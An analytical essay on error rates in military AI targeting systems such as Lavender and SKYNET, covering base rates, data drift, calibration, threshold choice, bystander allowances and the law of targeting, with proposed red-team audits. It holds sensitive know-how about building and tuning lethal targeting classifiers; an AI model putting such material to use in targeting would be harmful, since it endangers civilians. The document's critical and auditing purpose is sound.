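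The legal defence of signature strikes begins with the fact that an attacker need not know a target's name. A soldier who sees a civilian firing a mortar may shoot him without finding out who he is. Heller, an international lawyer, accepted in 2013 that some signature strikes comply with the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. He argued that others violate it, or would comply only with evidence about the target that the United States was unlikely to have.

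Critics object most strongly to signatures that do not describe a hostile act, such as being a young man in a particular district. Someone who fits that description could have almost any occupation. According to SIPRI's 2025 report, experts still disagree about how specific a target profile must be. Some think that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person individually, while others stress that the law leaves armed forces broad discretion. The report adds that this discretion would not cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors. A red team's findings could therefore matter in law, because a commander who has been shown that a signature regularly picks out ambulance crews would struggle to call the next such error unforeseeable.

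It is unclear how often phone records supplied the signature. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but the remark does not show what other evidence those decisions required. The Intercept reported only that some of the civilians and unidentified "militants" killed in US drone strikes may have been targeted because of their calling patterns.

Mistakes about unidentified people are also hard to count. Outsiders could dispute Zaidan's score because he was a well-known journalist with colleagues who could speak for him. The national security blog emptywheel used his case to argue that US agencies should account better for the unknown "military aged males" they kill. If nobody establishes who the dead were, an army may record a wrongly targeted reporter or farmer as a militant, and that record may later become a training label.

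### When everyone changes phones

A sign that works in peacetime can become almost useless in war. The SIPRI report calls the general problem "data drift", meaning that conditions change during a conflict until the training data no longer match them, for example because civilians move around differently.

In an invented population of 100,000, 1.5 percent of people are operatives. The model checks whether each person has recently changed phones. In peacetime, 30 percent of operatives and 3 percent of everyone else have done so. When war breaks out, operatives change phones more often to avoid surveillance, and civilians change them because they have lost, broken or given away their old ones.

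| | Peacetime | War |
|---|---|---|
| Operatives who changed phones | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 900 of 1,500 (60%) |
| Others who changed phones | 2,955 of 98,500 (3%) | 39,400 of 98,500 (40%) |
| Everyone who changed phones | 3,405 | 40,300 |
| Chance that someone who changed phones is an operative | 13.2% | 2.2% |

A model trained in peacetime still assigns each person who changes phones a 13 percent probability of being an operative, about six times the true figure, and it now does so for nearly twelve times as many people. An analyst who studied only operatives would miss the problem, because he would see them changing phones twice as often as before and might conclude that the sign had become more useful. Its usefulness depends on how much more common it is among operatives than among everyone else, and that ratio has fallen from 10 to 1.5.

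Switching from probabilities to rankings does not solve this. An army that nominates only the thousand people with the highest scores will not nominate more people, but the model will still rank people who changed phones far above similar people who didn't, even though changing phones is now weak evidence.

Something similar could have happened in Gaza with changes of address. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered the more than one million people in the north to move south within 24 hours. A model that treated repeated moves as suspicious would have raised people's scores for following the army's instructions and then moving again as the fighting spread. It is not public whether Lavender used this feature during the war, or whether its operators retrained it after the evacuation. Retraining would have required recent examples of both operatives and civilians, since the older ones recorded how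 people behaved before the war.

### Do many weak signs make a strong case?

Defenders of scoring can reply that changing a phone would never put anyone on a list by itself. According to Abraham, a person needed several incriminating features to get a high rating. Intelligence agencies also routinely combine weak signs. The CIA used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier and found bin Laden's hiding place through him.

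Several weak signs can together be strong evidence that a person is an operative, if the signs are independent. This means that, among operatives and among other people, having one sign doesn't make another more likely. Suppose 1.5 percent of people are operatives, so the odds that a given person is one are about 1 to 66. If he shows five independent signs, each three times as common among operatives as among other people, each sign multiplies the odds by three. Together they multiply the odds by 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which raises his chance of being an operative to 79 percent.

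But signs often occur together because they have the same cause. When a family loses its home to a bombing, the father may change his address, buy a new phone, get a new SIM card, join a WhatsApp group for displaced people, and switch the phone off for hours because he cannot charge it. If losing a home this way is three times as common among operatives and always produces these five signs, together they multiply the odds by three, and the chance that he is an operative is only 4 percent. Real cases will usually fall between this case and one where the signs are independent. If the five signs are worth as much as two independent ones, the chance is 12 percent.

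Some models can learn which signs tend to occur together. SKYNET's best results came from one of these, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and does not have to treat the signs as independent. But it can learn only the connections present in its training data. If few people in peacetime lost a home, a phone and their electricity in the same week, the model has had little chance to learn that one bomb can explain all three.

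Human analysts rely on the same signs and can make the same mistake. The SIPRI report acknowledges that targeting relied on proxies before AI, and Bruun and Bo note that unexamined human assumptions have had dire consequences throughout military history. B. said that after the attack of October 7, 2023, he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because anger can distort how a person judges a file, while a formula applies the same weights to every case.

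Any wrong weight in the formula also affects every case. A model that gives too much weight to new phones will do so for everyone in the territory within hours, while an analyst who makes the same mistake can misjudge only the cases he has time to read, and he can look into why a particular man bought a new phone. Bruun and Bo argue that speed, scale and opacity make bias in AI more dangerous than human bias, because they leave users less time and information to notice it. This argument is much weaker if analysts investigate each nomination properly, but doing so would use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

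### Testing the features

A red team could start with civilians whose work produces suspicious-looking records, such as journalists, medics and aid workers. It would keep their phones out of the training data, run them through the model, and compare the share that score above the threshold with the same share in the general population. If the model flags 6 of 200 journalists but only 2 in 1,000 people overall, journalists are 15 times as likely to be flagged. Relatives of known operatives and recently displaced families would also make good comparison groups, because the relatives have suspicious contacts and the families have disrupted lives, but neither group has a hostile role.

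A small test group can make a model look safer than it is. If the model flags none of 300 medics, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which is the 95 percent upper limit given by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. Testing larger groups carries a different risk. Bruun and Bo warn that making data more representative means collecting more information about local people, and a database of reporters' phones would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The team should therefore keep the records separate from the targeting system and delete them after the test.

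Next, the team would remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and see which names leave the list. If a name disappears when the team removes phone changes, the nomination depended heavily on them, and an analyst should find out why that person changed phones. Because related features can carry similar information, the list may barely change if the team removes handset changes but leaves SIM changes in. The team should therefore also remove whole groups of related features, such as everything that displacement would affect, and compare the result with the ordinary variation between training runs.

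These tests have to use the model that the army actually runs, because a feature that performs badly in one model may perform well in another. The SKYNET slides describe a simple method that compared each phone with the average courier. Cutting the features down to the outgoing ones raised its false-positive rate from 20 to 43 percent, at a setting that missed half the couriers. With the same outgoing features, the random forest lowered the rate to 0.18 percent. All of these figures are rough because they come from just seven couriers.

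The last group of tests uses data collected after training. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reports that the NSA appears never to have tested SKYNET on such data. It quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball as saying that the agency's accuracy figures would be worthless if it had tested the model on the records it trained on. According to the slides, the team left each courier out of the training data before testing the model on him, which partly addresses Ball's concern. But leaving out one of seven couriers from the same collection doesn't measure how the model would perform on couriers found later, or after the others had changed their habits.

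The team can check new data without knowing who the operatives are by counting how many people show each sign every week. In the invented example, the share of the population with a new phone jumps from 3.4 to 40.3 percent. Such a jump can show that the sign's old weight is no longer safe to use, though finding its new weight requires newly confirmed operatives and civilians. Commanders could agree beforehand to suspend nominations when the share of people showing a sign changes by more than a set amount.

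The link between phone and person needs checking even more often, because a man can hand his phone to his brother in seconds. For a random sample of nominated phones, the team would ask when someone last confirmed who was carrying each one, and whether that confirmation came from anything other than the phone's own records.

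## How many people does an accepted error rate put at risk?

Officers and journalists tend to summarize a targeting model's test results in one percentage, such as "90 percent accurate" or a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent. That percentage alone isn't enough to work out how often the system's nominations are wrong. Two systems can wrongly flag the same tiny share of civilians while one is right about most of the people it flags and the other is wrong about nearly all of them. The published figures for SKYNET and Lavender are close to an example of this.

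### From error rates to people

Precision, the share of flagged people who are real targets, depends on the base rate (b), the miss rate (m) and the false-positive rate (f). Correct flags make up b × (1 − m) of the population, which is the share of people who are targets times the share of targets the model catches. Wrong flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

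precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table applies the model from the opening example, which had a 20 percent miss rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate, to four invented populations of 100,000 people.

| Real targets in the population | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
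| 10,000 (1 in 10) | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The model is equally good at telling targets from non-targets in all four rows. The number of wrong flags hardly changes, because the great majority of people in every row are non-targets, but the number of correct flags falls from 8,000 to 8. An army could test this model on men it had detained near a battlefield, one in ten of them a fighter, and accurately report 90 percent precision. If the army then used the model to scan a city where one person in a thousand was a fighter, 93 percent of the people it flagged would not be fighters.

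*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) also gives the rule in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a target by the likelihood ratio, (1 − m) / f. Here the ratio is 80, which is strong evidence, but if one person in 10,000 is a target, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise only to about 1 to 125. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that a person is probably guilty because the evidence against them would rarely point to an innocent person.

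Courts have the same problem with COMPAS, software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that a COMPAS flag for violent reoffending multiplies the odds of it by 4.3. In the test data, 17.3 percent of all defendants reoffended violently, on a fairly broad definition, as did 47 percent of those flagged. Rearrest for a violent felony before trial is rarer, typically 2 to 5 percent. If a flag multiplied the odds of rearrest by the same factor, 18 percent of flagged defendants would be rearrested at a base rate of 5 percent, and 8 percent at a base rate of 2 percent.

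Overall accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, is even less informative when targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a target, a program that never flags anybody is 99.99 percent accurate.

A system that requires many suspicious signs at once can still flag innocent people. Pollanen imagines one that tracks 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of showing, and flags anyone who shows at least 15. An innocent person's chance of showing 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, which raises the chance of a false alarm to about 0.02 percent. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. This assumes that the signs are independent. If they tend to occur together, as they do when a family loses its home, Pollanen expects more false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce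 false alarms but miss more targets.

### SKYNET's two percentages

The SKYNET team scored each of the seven couriers' phones with a model trained on the other six. It then found the threshold at which the models would miss half of the couriers' phones, and counted each of the 100,000 random Pakistani phones that scored above it as a false alarm.

The NSA slides report two results for the team's best method, the random forest:

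| Training examples | False-positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Out of 100,000 phones | Out of 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Known couriers plus phone numbers from reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

Press accounts blurred the difference. The two rates came from different training data, but The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) presented 0.008 percent as the agency's claim and 0.18 percent as a higher rate from some tests. The article also treated 99,000 phones as 99,000 people, though someone with two SIM cards may be counted twice.

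The lower rate is hard to interpret because the slides published by The Intercept don't show whether the added phone numbers were also used as test cases. If they were, the rate depends partly on phones whose owners are not known to have been confirmed as couriers; otherwise, it still depends on seven people.

Both error rates are also imprecise. Eight false alarms in 100,000 is a small count, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 per 100,000. Among 55 million phones, that would mean roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms. The miss rate is much less certain, because a model that misses four of seven couriers could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent.

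The team also reported a "mean reciprocal rank" of about 1/10, which is the average of 1 divided by each courier's rank. This doesn't mean that a typical courier ranked tenth, because a single high-ranking courier can account for nearly all of the average. If one of seven couriers came second and the other six were thousands of places down, the average would be about 1/14, which is the figure the team reported after adding the extra phone numbers. Other rankings would also give 1/14, so readers can't tell from this number whether the model was good at finding couriers in general or had found one who stood out.

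Calculating precision from these rates requires the number of couriers in Pakistan, which no outsider knows. Suppose there were 1,000, each with one phone, and the model correctly flagged 500 of them. Precision would be about 0.5 percent at the higher false-positive rate and 10 percent at the lower one. To reach 90 percent precision, the model could wrongly flag only about 56 of the 55 million phones, or about one in a million. The agency's lowest reported false-positive rate was about 80 times that.

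However, the team examined the 500 highest-scoring phones, 0.0009 percent of the total, and the slides do not show anyone drawing up a list of 99,000. Even if all 500 phones had belonged to innocent people, the false-positive rate would have been only 0.0009 percent. A tiny false-positive rate therefore does not ensure that a short list drawn from a huge population contains any targets.

### Leads or targets?

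The best-known criticism of SKYNET came from the data scientist Patrick Ball, who told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the agency's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. His point about the amount of data is hard to dispute, because a miss rate estimated from seven couriers is very uncertain. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise also thought that so few examples could make the results look too good. The team left each courier out of the training data before scoring him, but this only partly answers Ball's complaint about validation, because couriers the agency had not found may have used their phones quite differently.

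The main reply to the critics is that the slides describe a way to find leads and do not show that anyone attacked the people SKYNET flagged. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether SKYNET's results were a basis for targeting decisions. The article calls it more likely that analysts and commanders used such tools as one source among several. Treinen expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

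The death totals support this reply. Privacy International puts the number of people killed by drone strikes since 2004 at 2,500 to 4,000. A list of 99,000 people is about 25 times even the higher estimate, so the United States cannot have been attacking everyone above that threshold. It could still have attacked some of them, and neither the totals nor the slides show whether it did.

Low precision can be acceptable for finding leads. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) argues that a search for something very rare and very dangerous has to accept many false positives at first, and then narrow them down in a second step. Suppose the second step uses independent evidence and is 100 times as likely to confirm a courier as an innocent person. It would raise precision from 10 percent to about 92 percent, but from 0.5 percent to only about 34 percent.

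Just Security warns that every stage of such a process adds some doubt, and that analysis of phone records could gradually replace evidence of what a person has done. It sees no special legal problem with a source that is sometimes wrong, since informants are too. The main issue is how much weight people give it. An analyst who knows that a lead has a 1 in 200 chance of being right will treat it differently from an analyst who has heard only that the false alarm rate is 0.18 percent.

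### What Lavender's 10 percent counts

Lavender's reported error rate is a percentage of the people it flagged, because the army checked a random sample of the system's selections to get it. Abraham also gives the error as "approximately 10 percent of cases", in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted. A reader who took "cases" to mean everyone Lavender rated would conclude that it had misjudged about 230,000 people.

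Abraham's sources said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 percent of them were misidentified, that is 3,700 people. The IDF denies that such a kill list existed.

If a 10 percent error rate produced 3,700 mistakes, the false-positive rate among Gaza's 2.3 million residents would be only about 0.16 percent. A spokesman could truthfully say that the system had correctly left more than 99.8 percent of civilians off the list, which sounds nearly perfect but describes the same mistakes.

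Lavender's false-positive rate is almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18 percent. Yet Lavender's reported precision was 90 percent, while SKYNET's would have been about 0.5 percent if there were 1,000 couriers. The difference comes mostly from the base rate. Lavender's 33,300 correct names would be about one resident of Gaza in 70, while 1,000 couriers would be one phone in 55,000. If militants had been that rare in Gaza, there would have been only about 42 of them, and the same false-positive rate would still have put about 3,700 civilians on the list.

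Even the 0.16 percent rate makes the system look better than it should, because it counts every small child as someone the system correctly left off the list. If adult men made up a quarter of the population, and nearly all the wrongly flagged people were adult men, the rate among civilian men would be about 0.7 percent, or roughly one in 150.

A check of several hundred names can measure precision only roughly. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the 95 percent margin of error would be 3.4 percentage points either way. The true share of wrong names could be from 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people. This range accounts only for chance in which names were sampled, and it assumes that the checkers' standard was right. If one in ten of the people they passed was a civilian, 19 percent of the list would be wrong, or about 7,000 people. A bigger sample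 would not correct that, because the checkers would keep making the same mistake.

The sample also cannot show how many militants the system missed, because the checkers looked only at people it had selected. Lavender's defenders could reasonably argue that human analysts also make mistakes, perhaps in more than 10 percent of cases. To find out whether Lavender was better or worse than the manual process it replaced, the army would have to check a sample of manually approved names in the same way.

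None of these figures is a count of deaths. The army may never have attacked some of the people on the list, and an attack on a home endangers everyone inside. One of Abraham's sources, an officer identified as A., gave the example of a house containing one operative and ten civilians. Suppose the army strikes 1,000 such houses, and in 100 of them the marked man is not a militant. The 11,000 people inside would include 900 militants, 100 misidentified men and 10,000 others. The "10 percent error" includes only the 100 misidentified men. Even if the system had made no mistakes, militants would have been only 9 percent of the people in the houses, instead of 8 percent.

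Whether strikes like these were lawful depends on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Two sources told Abraham that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, but the IDF says commanders assess each strike. On either account, the risk to civilians depends on more than how accurately a system picks names.

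### Questions for any quoted accuracy

When someone quotes an accuracy figure, a red team should first ask what it is a percentage of. The best answer gives counts of the people the model scored, the people it flagged, and each kind of mistake the checkers found. The team can calculate every rate from these counts, which it couldn't recover from a single percentage. It should also distinguish a person's own score from the accuracy of the list, because a list that is 90 percent correct overall can still include people near the cut-off who are much more likely to be civilians.

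The team should then ask which people the developers used to measure the error rate. Early SKYNET experiments had an equal error rate, the point at which the false-positive and miss rates match, of 10 to 20 percent. According to the slides, the same type of detector did "much worse" when the developers compared couriers with phones seen in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In the COMPAS data, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* found a false-positive rate of 4.9 percent for white defendants and 14.2 percent for Black defendants. For a targeting model, the team would want separate rates for adult men, police officers and displaced people, with enough people in each group to make those rates meaningful.

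The team should also ask whose judgements the model was tested against, and whether those people knew the model's score, which could have influenced them. The most useful civilians to include in the test are those whom analysts once suspected and then cleared, because the model is likely to mistake them for targets. But an army may not have kept their records. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes an after-action report on an earlier conflict, which found that the Israeli military had not collected data on the targets its analysts had rejected. Without such cases, a system may look good because most of the civilians in the test were easy to recognise.

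An accuracy figure also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Lavender's list grew when officers lowered the threshold, and people with lower ratings are presumably more likely to be civilians. The 90 percent result therefore applies to the 37,000 names on the list at its peak only if the sample came from a list with the same threshold.

Finally, the team needs the date of the check. Abraham's sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the sample check. By then, the evacuation of northern Gaza had begun, and displacement continued for months. A red team would ask the army to check a new sample after each large displacement and to stop relying on the old error rate until the results came in.

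## Where should the threshold sit, and what does moving it do?

Raising the threshold leaves more real targets off the list, and lowering it puts more civilians on. An army can't use the scores to decide which mistake to prefer, because that depends on how bad it considers each one. Anyone who picks a threshold is making that comparison, knowingly or not.

### What a 90 percent cut-off implies

Suppose a correct strike gains B and a wrong strike costs H, measured in the same units. If p is the chance that a candidate is a lawful target, a strike gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. On average, it does more good than harm only if:

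p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which to strike:

p > H / (H + B)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Charles Elkan, who also co-wrote the standard correction for unlabelled data. Each cut-off corresponds to a ratio between the two stakes:

| Cut-off | Cost of a wrong strike, compared with the gain from a correct one |
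|---|---|
| 50% | Equal |
| 75% | 3 times as large |
| 90% | 9 times as large |
| 99% | 99 times as large |

An army that sets its threshold for striking at 90 percent therefore treats a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. The rule cannot show that nine is the right number, but it gives people a specific number to debate.

The stakes also differ between people on the list, so each case needs its own threshold rather than a single cut-off. Striking a man alone in a field puts fewer bystanders at risk than striking one in a block of flats, and stopping a rocket crew about to fire matters more than striking an off-duty guard. A single cut-off also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often the best choice when a case is close to the threshold.

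The rule alone sets no lower limit on the threshold. If an army judged the benefit of a correct strike to be 99 times the harm of a wrong one, the threshold would be 1 percent, and by following the rule it would kill a man who was 98 percent likely to be a civilian. The law of war forbids that, however valuable the target might be.

### When a score of 90 is not a 90 percent chance

The p in the rule has to be a real probability. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a model is calibrated, a decision-maker who sees only its score can do no better than to use that score as p.

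Abraham's sources said that Lavender's rating from 1 to 100 expressed how likely a person was to be a militant. If the rating were instead a percentile rank, each point would cover about 23,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and the top two points would contain 46,000 people regardless of how many militants there were.

A model's percentages can be badly wrong if its training data had a different mix of people from the population it is used on. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a formula for moving the threshold when the mix changes. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of militants and civilians, then use it on a population with 66 civilians for every militant. In the training data, a score of 90 percent means the odds that someone is a militant are 9 to 1. In the population, the odds are 66 times lower, or about 1 to 7, which is a 12 percent chance. To nominate only people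 with at least a 90 percent chance of being militants, the army would have to set the threshold at 99.8 percent.

Outsiders do not know what Lavender's ratings meant, but a red team with access could find out. It could take 200 people who scored about 90 and ask analysts who had not seen the scores to judge from other evidence whether each person was a militant. If the analysts confirmed only 120, a score of 90 would mean a 60 percent chance that the person was a militant. An army that struck at that score would be treating a wrong strike as only 1.5 times as bad as a correct one is good, while believing that it was treating it as nine times as bad.

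### The last names added to the list

An average can conceal how unreliable the lowest-scoring names are. In this invented list, the army starts with the highest scores and lowers the threshold twice:

| Names added | Correct among them | Length of whole list | Correct on whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93% | 30,000 | 93% |
| 7,000 | 77% | 37,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 47,000 | 81% |

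After the army first lowers the threshold, it can truthfully report that its list is 90 percent correct, even though nearly a quarter of the 7,000 names it just added are wrong. After it lowers the threshold again, half of the new names are wrong, but the list as a whole is still 81 percent correct.

Someone deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know how accurate the added names would be. Adding the 7,000 names brings in 5,390 militants and 1,610 civilians, or 3.3 militants for each civilian, while the average accuracy of 90 percent would give nine. Accuracy is lower still for the names right at the cut-off. If it fell evenly from 84 to 70 percent across the 7,000, the last man added would have a 30 percent chance of being a civilian.

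An ordinary random check is poor at detecting this. A sample of 300 from the list of 37,000 would include only about 57 of the last 7,000 names, so their error rate could be measured only to within about 11 percentage points either way. A red team should therefore ask for a separate sample from just above the threshold and, before anyone lowers the threshold, another from just below it.

### Lowering the bar to find more targets

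In his 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 said his team ranked the earlier tool's results and set the threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. B., the senior officer, said that during the war, on days when too few people had ratings high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the officers were under constant pressure, that people shouted at them to bring more targets, and that they got through the existing ones very quickly.

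Ynet quotes an intelligence officer who also described constant demands for targets, but he may be one of Abraham's six sources, so his account may not be independent. The IDF says it has no system for predicting who is a terrorist. If that is right, there was no such threshold to lower, although the lecture described one.

Under the cost rule, a shortage of targets is not in itself a reason to lower the threshold, because it doesn't make the next man on the list more likely to be a militant or make killing him by mistake less harmful. A lower threshold could make sense if strikes had become more valuable that day, for example because an attack was imminent. B. didn't give a reason like that. He described pressure to produce more targets.

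A daily quota lowers the threshold automatically as the best candidates run out. If an army worked down the invented list at 1,000 names a day, it would nominate about 70 civilians a day for the first 30 days, 230 a day for the next week, and then 500 a day. The daily total would stay the same, so a commander who watched only that total would not notice the rise in civilians.

Widening the definition of an operative also lengthens the list, even if the threshold stays the same. A cut-off of 90 that once meant a 90 percent chance of fighting for Hamas could come to mean a 90 percent chance of working for it in some capacity. B. said "it would be a shame to waste bombs" on the police officers and civil defence staff whom the broader definition brought in, since they did not really endanger soldiers. By his account, there was little to gain from striking them, so the rule calls for a higher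 cut-off. Opinio Juris notes a claim in the press reports that Unit 8200 "tweaked" the search parameters in the first weeks of the war, but outsiders do not know which parameters. A red team would need a dated record of every change to the definition and the threshold, with the reason for each.

### Fifteen or twenty bystanders

The harm from a wrong nomination also depends on how many other people an army is willing to kill along with the target. The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative changed during the war. B. said the army lowered it to five after a week, which made it hard to strike a man whose whole family was at home, and later raised it again. Abraham's sources said the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting some senior commanders.

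The IDF denies setting acceptable harm by category. RUSI points to a precedent for fixed numbers, the "cut-off value" that US forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan. An army can use such a number just to decide which strikes need a more senior officer's approval, and still weigh every strike below it. Abraham's sources said that nobody did this weighing for strikes on junior militants.

For every 100 homes struck, the table counts the deaths in homes where the marked man was not a militant. It assumes each strike kills the marked man and the full number of bystanders allowed.

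| Bystanders allowed per strike | Deaths if 90% of names are correct | Deaths if 77% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 23 |
| 5 | 60 | 138 |
| 15 | 160 | 368 |
| 20 | 210 | 483 |

With an allowance of 15, a "10 percent error" can mean up to 160 deaths in 100 strikes rather than 10. The allowance is a ceiling, so actual deaths would usually be lower.

These deaths also differ legally from those in the other homes. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that attackers must verify the target before they assess proportionality, because the proportionality rule covers only attacks on lawful targets. If the marked man is a shopkeeper, killing him brings no military advantage that could justify the deaths of his family. The commander who approved the strike may have acted lawfully if he had good reason to believe the man was a militant, but an allowance written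 for militants doesn't give him that reason.

The allowance also changes what a threshold implies about the army's values. Count everything in civilian lives, and let v be the value that the army places on killing one junior militant and k the number of bystanders who die in each strike. A correct strike gains v − k. A wrong one costs k + 1, because the marked man is a civilian too. The cost rule then becomes:

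p > (k + 1) / (v + 1)

A 90 percent threshold fits an army that values killing a junior militant at one-ninth of a civilian life when there are no bystanders, and at nearly 17 civilian lives when there are 15. Commanders do not decide strikes with this calculation, and the legal test of proportionality does not reduce to one. But a red team needs to know how many bystanders the army will accept before it can tell how cautious a 90 percent threshold is.

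The choice of weapon matters for the same reason. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save expensive ones, and that this meant destroying the whole house. The IDF replies that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that aircraft systems calculate the release point so that they hit with high precision, and that most of the munitions it uses are guided. If the sources are right, the army accepted the most harm to bystanders in strikes on its least important targets.

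### How much doubt the law allows

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It also requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify likely binds all states as customary law.

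Wolf's article uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate. It argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, including the choice of classification method and features, not only when an officer looks at a name. On that view, the people who set a threshold are taking part in verification.

Some doubt is almost always present in war, so the rule cannot forbid every attack in which any doubt remains. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt makes this point in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), on Articles of War, a law blog run from the US military academy at West Point. Armed forces use words rather than numbers to describe the confidence they require. A card issued to US troops in Iraq called for "reasonable certainty", and US policy on counterterrorism strikes called for "near certainty".

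Schmitt opposes turning such phrases into a fixed number. He argues that the law requires a reasonable judgement in the circumstances, and that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable and less when a mistake would do more harm. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, had earlier criticised the tendency to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* similarly argues that the law itself may require something close to near certainty away from active war zones, in the situations where US policy once required it.

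In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a former military lawyer objects to telling a commander that he must presume a person is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Software makes this problem harder to avoid, because an army that nominates everyone above a score has chosen a number, even if its lawyers believe no number can be right. *The law of targeting’s mechanisation and objectivisation* describes a tension between the law, which is fairly indeterminate, and AI, which needs clear parameters.

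Schmitt's position and the cost rule both allow more doubt when a target is more valuable and less when a mistake would be worse, so neither supports a single threshold for everyone. They also suggest that an army should be more certain about a junior fighter than about a commander. One of Abraham's sources defended doing the reverse, saying it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. That may be a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but it leaves the army less certain about junior militants, whom it has less reason to kill.

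The United States changed its position on doubt about civilian status in 2023. Its *Law of War Manual* had said since 2015 that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and that such a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the revised text requires commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates that he is a lawful target. They may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The revision sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out "mere speculation", such as treating someone as a target only because he is a man of military age.

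Critics thought the change went too far. The retired general Charles Dunlap argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that it could endanger both civilians and troops. Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* objected to calling the requirement a presumption at all. Schmitt welcomed the revision but accepted that the word might make some troops too cautious.

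The 2023 wording appears to be the latest. How much it requires in practice depends partly on staffing, because the manual judges a decision by the time and resources reasonably available, among other things. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has since cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the Pentagon may partly restore the civilian-protection programme. A department with fewer people to check targets can claim more often that a further check was not feasible, even if it caused the shortage itself.

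Human Rights Watch raises a more basic objection, that a suspicion score creates a presumption that someone is a target, although the law requires the opposite presumption. This isn't true of every scoring model, because a calibrated model starts from the base rate and so rates a person as very probably a civilian until the signs indicate otherwise. The objection is much stronger against the practice that Abraham's sources described, in which staff had to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders, so a person lost the presumption of civilian status on reaching whatever score the army had chosen that day.

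### The case for accepting statistical error

The officers who defended Lavender acknowledged that it made mistakes. One told Abraham that there was no "zero-error" policy and that the army treated mistakes statistically, so even if officers could not be sure about a particular man, they knew that the results were acceptable overall. Another said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, so an army has to accept the machine's margin of error and the risk of attacking the wrong person.

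Analysts really were short of time. If building a case took ten hours, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would need about a year to get through 37,000 names, and the militants among them could go on fighting in the meantime. In a comment on the Opinio Juris article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, wrote that having a lawyer review every file is good practice when feasible but isn't always possible in a large war. He also warned against relying on unnamed sources, and suggested that technology could improve targeting and reduce harm to civilians.

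Human analysts make mistakes too, so a critic who compares Lavender with perfect human judgement is using a standard no army has met. B. had reason to trust a formula over a soldier who had just lost a friend. If analysts wrongly identified 20 percent of targets and the machine 10 percent, replacing the analysts with the machine would halve the number of wrong nominations on a list of the same length.

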